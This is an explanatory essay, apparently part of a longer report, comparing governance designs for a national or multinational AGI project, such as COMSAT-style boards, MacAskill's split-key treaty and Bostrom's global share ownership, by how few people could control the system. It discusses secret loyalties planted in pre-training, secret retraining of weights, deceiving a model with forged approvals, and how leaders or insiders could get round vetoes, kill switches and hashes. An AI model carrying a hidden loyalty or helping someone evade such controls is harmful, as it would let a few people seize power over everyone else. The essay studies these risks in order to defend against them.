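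Congress used to have a partial remedy. Under a 1935 Supreme Court decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, it could bar the president from removing members of an independent commission without a good reason. President Trump tested that rule in March 2025 by firing Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause. In June 2026 the Court sided with him six to three, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* that Congress may no longer stop the president from firing members of such commissions at will if they exercise executive power. The Federal Reserve remains an exception, as DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes.

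The ruling weakens two of the stronger designs for controlling AI. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public AI fund, introduced eleven days before the ruling, would give the fund's commissioners the same protection from removal that the law had given Slaughter, the FTC member whose firing the Court allowed (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). Hastings-Woodhouse's expert board has the same problem, because a body that can forbid a training run exercises executive power at least as clearly as a trade regulator does. Congress could argue that an AI board should get the same exception as the Federal Reserve, but approving training runs doesn't look much like setting interest rates.

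A safer approach is to have someone other than the president fill some of the seats. Congress can't fill them itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress can't appoint people who carry out the law. But it can create a private company, as it did in 1962 when it set up COMSAT to build a satellite network with other countries. The president appointed only three of COMSAT's fifteen directors, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Six represented telecommunications carriers, and six represented the general public, who owned half the shares.

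If an AGI company had a board like COMSAT's and acted by majority vote, a president would need the votes of five directors he hadn't chosen. Those directors might be easy to persuade, though, since investors in a lab could profit from whatever the president wanted to do. A court might also decide that a company with government powers was part of the government, which could let the president remove its directors.

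### How many people have to agree?

For example, suppose four directors must all approve any use of a project's system, but the president can dismiss and replace them at will. The president alone can still decide how the system is used.

A nine-member board that needs six votes to make a decision could take the directors' place. If the president can replace five members and the merged labs' shareholders choose the other four, the president can count on five votes and needs one more, so the deciding group is two people. If two allied governments also get a veto, their leaders must agree, and the group grows to four.

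The smallest group that could control the project consists of the president, one person for each vote the president is short of, and one for each outside veto. If the president can fill enough seats to supply all the required votes, the shortfall is zero.

| Arrangement | Votes needed | Seats the president can refill | Outside vetoes | Deciding group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four directors | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
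| Nine-member board | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| The same board with two allied vetoes | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, if all nine members are federal officials | 6 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

The last row shows the effect of the *Slaughter* ruling. If the president can refill every seat, the board adds nothing to the count, and only the allies restrain him. Details such as the voting threshold can matter as much as the number of seats. If the nine-member board needed five votes instead of six, the president could get all five from members he can replace.

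The count is only right if the extra people are independent, and they may not be. An ally that relies on American troops might find it hard to use its veto. A shareholder's director might want a government contract. The four people could also make a bargain at everyone else's expense, and four is still very few people to decide how anyone uses a superintelligence.

Adding vetoes also makes it harder to act when action is justified. If four people decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of approving a necessary emergency measure in time, all four would approve it only about 66% of the time. Barnett and Scher worried about this kind of paralysis. A charter could require fewer approvals to stop the system than to use it.

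### A project that trains but doesn't sell

Another approach is to limit what the project may do, so that controlling it matters less. Davidson and Hadshar suggest confining a single project to safety testing and pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general knowledge and skills from enormous amounts of data. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies. Those companies would train the models further to follow instructions and do particular jobs, and would compete to sell access.

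In a fuller version of this design, more than five companies would sell the adapted models, and a strict ban would keep the project out of every other business. The project couldn't charge monopoly prices or build products that favored itself. Each company would write its own model specification, so no single set of rules would determine whom all the country's AI systems obeyed. Since only one organization could train larger models, American labs wouldn't race each other to build them.

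To learn whether a model can hack a power grid or speed up AI research, safety testers have to turn it into an agent and let it try, so the project would have capable agents before any company received the model. The ban would forbid using these agents for anything but testing, but someone outside the project would have to read the logs to know whether the staff obeyed. The companies would also all start from the same model, so a secret loyalty planted in pre-training might survive their adaptations and spread to every product they sold.

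The project's leaders could undo the arrangement more quietly by interpreting "nearly as good" loosely. They might repeatedly hold back their best model for more safety tests. Some of those delays would be sensible, which would make the dishonest ones hard to spot.

Davidson and Hadshar's rule on selling weights would define the permitted gap more exactly, setting it at a tenth of the effective computation used to train the leading lab's best model. Effective computation is the number of calculations adjusted for better methods, so a training run counts double if it uses a new technique that gets the same result from half the calculations. The rule would limit how far ahead the leader can get, and buyers would own a copy that the leader can't switch off.

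If effective computation grew tenfold a year, the buyers would be about a year behind. If it grew tenfold a month during an intelligence explosion, they would be only a month behind, but a month might then be enough for the leader to win. The leader could also avoid the rule by skipping sizes. Suppose its last model took one unit of effective computation and its next takes 100. It has no ten-unit model to sell, so its rivals stay a hundredfold behind. A better rule would require it to train the ten-unit model as well. Regulators would also need to know about the leader's secret techniques, since effective computation depends on them.

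The rule was meant for a leader whose rivals could build on the weights they bought. Under a single national project, nobody else would train frontier models, so buyers could run and adapt the weights but never catch up. The weights would still be useful to them if the project turned against them. However, each buyer would give foreign governments another place to steal the weights from.

Davidson and Hadshar also mention limits on the project's right to make money, pay for advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. A project that couldn't earn anything would have to ask Congress for funds each year, which would give Congress more leverage than it would have under Harris and Harris's plan for private investors. But that leverage would shrink once the project had its data centers. A lobbying ban also does little if the project can win officials over with free intelligence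 reports or campaign advice from a superhuman system, so the charter would also need to limit what the project gives away.

### Who may rewrite the model's rules

Joint control of the model specification would stop one person from telling the model to put that person's orders first. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has such a rule. Outside parties could also share control. For example, any change could require approval from a court, a congressional committee and an allied government.

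It is hard to ensure that the model actually running matches the approved document. Someone with the weights could secretly retrain a copy or use a version without safeguards, while the official specification stayed the same. One partial remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the weights changes the code. Each party could record the approved model's code, and the data center's chips could block any other model from loading. This makes secret retraining harder, unless the person attempting it also controls the chips.

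A hash can't show that the approved model was trustworthy. If an engineer hid a loyalty in it during training, every party would be certifying a compromised model. A hash also can't stop someone from deceiving a trustworthy model, for instance by falsely telling it that the committee has approved an order. To prevent that, approvals would have to carry digital signatures that the model, or the machine running it, could check.

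### Allies who can only walk out

Allied governments are an obvious source of independent votes, because an American president can't dismiss a foreign prime minister. But they would have no votes in the public-private partnership that Belfield (2024) proposes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would pool money and chips to train frontier models. Other labs would gradually join, because chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else.

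Belfield considers giving each country a vote, requiring consensus, or weighting votes by financial contribution. He thinks all of these risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so the US government would be unlikely to accept them. He expects it to be "the primary decision-maker" and to notify or consult the other countries. By the count used above, the president alone would decide.

The allies' real power would come from being able to leave. The Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Belfield would start with a pilot project and have the partners decide every one or two years whether to fund a larger cluster, which would give them regular chances to refuse. But the Asian allies depend on the United States for defense against China, and Belfield doubts that they could replace it. Allies that left also couldn't take back the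 model they had already helped to train.

He argues that a joint project would make a surprise attack less likely, because a president would struggle to persuade several allies in secret. The argument would be strong if the allies had to consent, but if they only have a right to be told about decisions, a president could tell them afterward.

Under one option in the plan, the partnership could send the model's weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. This would restrain Washington more, because the allies would still have a powerful system if the president cut them off. Belfield mentions the option mainly as a way to distribute the benefits, but it could also be the most useful protection in the design. He would have inspectors prevent unauthorized copying or dangerous changes.

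### A monopoly on neutral ground

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further, proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They suggest putting it in a neutral country such as Singapore, where no great power would have custody of the weights. Everyone else would be limited to training runs of at most 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took by Belfield's figures.

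MAGIC is designed to prevent AI from escaping human control, but it is poorly suited to stopping people from misusing AI. Its scientists would work in separate groups, under surveillance, and could go to prison for disclosing secrets. No rival lab would have the expertise to expose misconduct. The authors don't say who would appoint the head or how the member states would vote, so nobody can work out which group would control its decisions. They also consider having fewer than ten coordinated labs, each choosing its own scientific direction. That would restore some independent experts but weaken security.

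A companion proposal, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), promises "democratic oversight" and a kill switch that world leaders could use in an emergency. Regulators would watch for danger, raise an alarm, and tell developers or computing companies to stop, and they would practice this in regular drills. That might work well against a reckless company, but if MAGIC's own leaders were the danger, the order to stop would go to leaders who were already ignoring orders.

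MAGIC would also set the computing limit for everyone else, and would lower it as methods improved. Lowering it makes technical sense, because a fixed limit would eventually allow dangerous models. But control over the limit would let a monopoly limit how capable its potential challengers could become.

### Six governments and a split key

The philosopher William MacAskill gives specific voting rules in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He bases them on Intelsat, the international organization that COMSAT managed, because the United States agreed to share control even though it had most of the technology. In 1964 the United States had 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. For some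 of those decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely.

The United States had agreed to negotiate again later in order to get a quick first agreement. New terms took effect in 1973, capping its share at 40% and eventually ending COMSAT's management. This is one of the best historical examples of a dominant country giving up control on schedule. But a communications satellite couldn't help the United States overpower its partners, and the American military had its own satellites. The United States also needed other countries to host ground stations and wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union.

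MacAskill's project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most matters alone. Major decisions would include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on its specification. They would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so at least six heads of government would have to approve. MacAskill wants the limits on the specification to prevent models from being loyal to any single country or person.

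Requiring six to agree is much better than requiring one, but the requirement applies only to decisions on the list. The list includes deploying a model but not using one inside the project, so the United States might be able to order secret research or hacking with its own votes. Enforcing the project's agreements also counts as a major decision, and nobody can reach two-thirds of the votes without the United States, so the other founders couldn't vote to enforce the treaty against the member most able to break it.

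The percentages contain another problem. MacAskill describes 52% as the American share of both the equity and the votes, but companies could buy up to 23% of the total equity as non-voting shares. If they bought the full 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Only the requirement for six founders would then stop it from making major decisions alone. The draft treaty in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, omits that requirement. This problem would be easy to fix, and MacAskill warns that his details are almost certainly wrong somewhere.

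His technical protections are more original. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide the key among the nine founders, six of whom would have to cooperate to unlock them. A method called Shamir's secret sharing can do this. If only two holders were needed, for example, the secret could be the number 7, where a straight line that rises by 3 at each step crosses the vertical axis. Each holder would get a different point on the line, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two holders could draw the line and find the 7, but one holder couldn't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To require six holders, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use a special kind of arithmetic so that five holders together learn nothing about the secret.

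The split key would be a strong answer to Davidson and Hadshar's question while the weights were in storage. Even a president who won every vote would not have a usable copy. The protection is much weaker once the model is running, because ordinary chips need the decrypted weights. Half of the project's computing would be on American soil, and someone there might copy the weights after the first lawful use. MacAskill proposes the split key only if it is technically feasible.

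MacAskill also wants kill switches that the leaders of all nine countries can reach, in case the United States seizes the data centers. If each country could stop the project alone, every added switch would raise the risk of a wrongful shutdown. Suppose each switch had a 1% chance per year of going off because of an error, a hacker or a spiteful leader. With nine independent switches, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 9% a year. He suspects that Washington wouldn't accept the switches. He mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own, but that could leave the American half running.

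The project's members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Five years would be a long time for temporary rules to govern a superintelligence. MacAskill tentatively favors an international project, but he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan because he now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial pressure would solve the alignment problem.

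### Letting foreigners buy in

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rather leave AGI with companies and spread their ownership around the world. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes one or more companies that sell shares to foreign citizens and governments, including rivals such as China. A cap of perhaps 20% could limit each country's share. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them. Bostrom thinks this would be quicker to set up than a treaty because it uses existing property law.

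Bostrom argues that a project owned by shareholders around the world would also be fairer than an American government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to nearly 1, when one person owns everything. If a fraction of the world's people shares an asset equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 minus that fraction. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that share ownership worldwide scores 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small, and both figures indicate extreme inequality. The coefficient also doesn't measure who controls the project, since Americans could own it equally while the president ran it.

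Ownership may not bring much control in Bostrom's company either. He suggests classes of shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each, though the numbers are only illustrations. If the company issued a million one-vote shares and 1,001 shares with 1,000 votes each, the holders of those 1,001 shares would own about 0.1% of the company and cast just over half the votes. Bostrom wants votes as well as profits to spread widely, but whether votes did would depend on who received the 1,000-vote shares, which he suggests giving to "key parties."

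The stronger argument for his plan is that it creates a "dual veto." The company could refuse to help the president, and the president could forbid the company to release a model. At least two people would have to agree to any use that needs both approvals. Wealthy and influential shareholders would also have money at stake if a president tried to seize the company. But the government can't forbid something it doesn't know about, so an executive could still act alone by using the system secretly.

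Bostrom also proposes a technical defense against seizure. Several foreign countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centers, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut down the data centers by stopping their messages, since only three would still be sending. But foreign governments would mainly be protecting their investments, so they might not shut down the data centers to protect American voters from a president who kept paying dividends.

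The same defenses could shield a dangerous chief executive. Promises against nationalization and data centers scattered across several countries would make it harder for a lawful government to take the system away from a company planning a coup. Bostrom's plan would help by keeping the government's power to regulate and even halt development. But he expects regulation to lag in a very fast transition, when much would depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions.

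### When a leader ignores the vote

In the invented example, the strongest arrangement required four people to agree. Suppose the president wants to use the system to break into the opposition party's computers, and both allied leaders refuse. The president tells the head of the data center to do it anyway. If the head obeys, the vetoes have no effect. If the head refuses and the president can replace that person, the deciding group is back to just the president.

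The main risk may come from someone other than the president. A security chief with a copy of the weights and enough chips could use the system without asking anyone. An engineer who had secretly trained the model to be loyal to them could control it without having the weights or a vote. Counting the people entitled to decide how the system is used is therefore an accurate measure of control only if nobody else can operate it.

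| Design | Fewest people entitled to order a use | What would hinder someone who ignored the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership | 1 | Allies could withhold the next chips, and might have their own copies of the model |
| MAGIC | Not specified | The host country could enter the site or cut its power |
| MacAskill's project | 1 for ordinary decisions, 6 for major ones | Split keys, kill switches and chips in other countries |
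| Bostrom's company | 2 if company and government must both approve | Foreign keys, if the data centers have them |

The best obstacles keep the system from working until other people do something. A president could ignore a court and just keep going, but ignoring Bostrom's foreign key holders would mean removing the locks from the chips or finding new chips. Engineers might manage that, but it could take time, and the key holders would know something was wrong from the moment they stopped sending their keys. A leader planning ahead could try to disable the locks beforehand, so the other countries would need inspectors in the buildings.

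Time and warning help only if Congress, the courts and the allies can use them to resist, and for that they would need good enough AI systems. That is the reason to share weights and access before a crisis. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends shared decision-making, transparency, shared access to AI, alignment audits and stronger security. The combination makes sense because each measure protects against a failure the others would miss. For example, sharing decisions wouldn't reveal that a model is secretly loyal to someone, and an audit wouldn't stop a president from giving dishonest people access to a model that passed it.

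One encouraging answer to Davidson and Hadshar is that an organization can build a powerful weapon and then give up control of it. The US Army did this when it obeyed the 1946 law that gave the atomic bomb program to a civilian commission. But the war was over by then, and the officers involved depended on Congress for money and on thousands of people to run the plants. An atomic bomb also couldn't have helped General Groves govern the country or work out how to keep his job, as AGI might.

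The transfer dispersed power less than it might seem. The president still decided whether to use the bomb, and under the *Slaughter* ruling a president could probably dismiss the members of a similar commission today. It didn't protect the allies either. Britain and Canada had contributed research and scientists, but Belfield notes that the United States denied them the bomb after the war.
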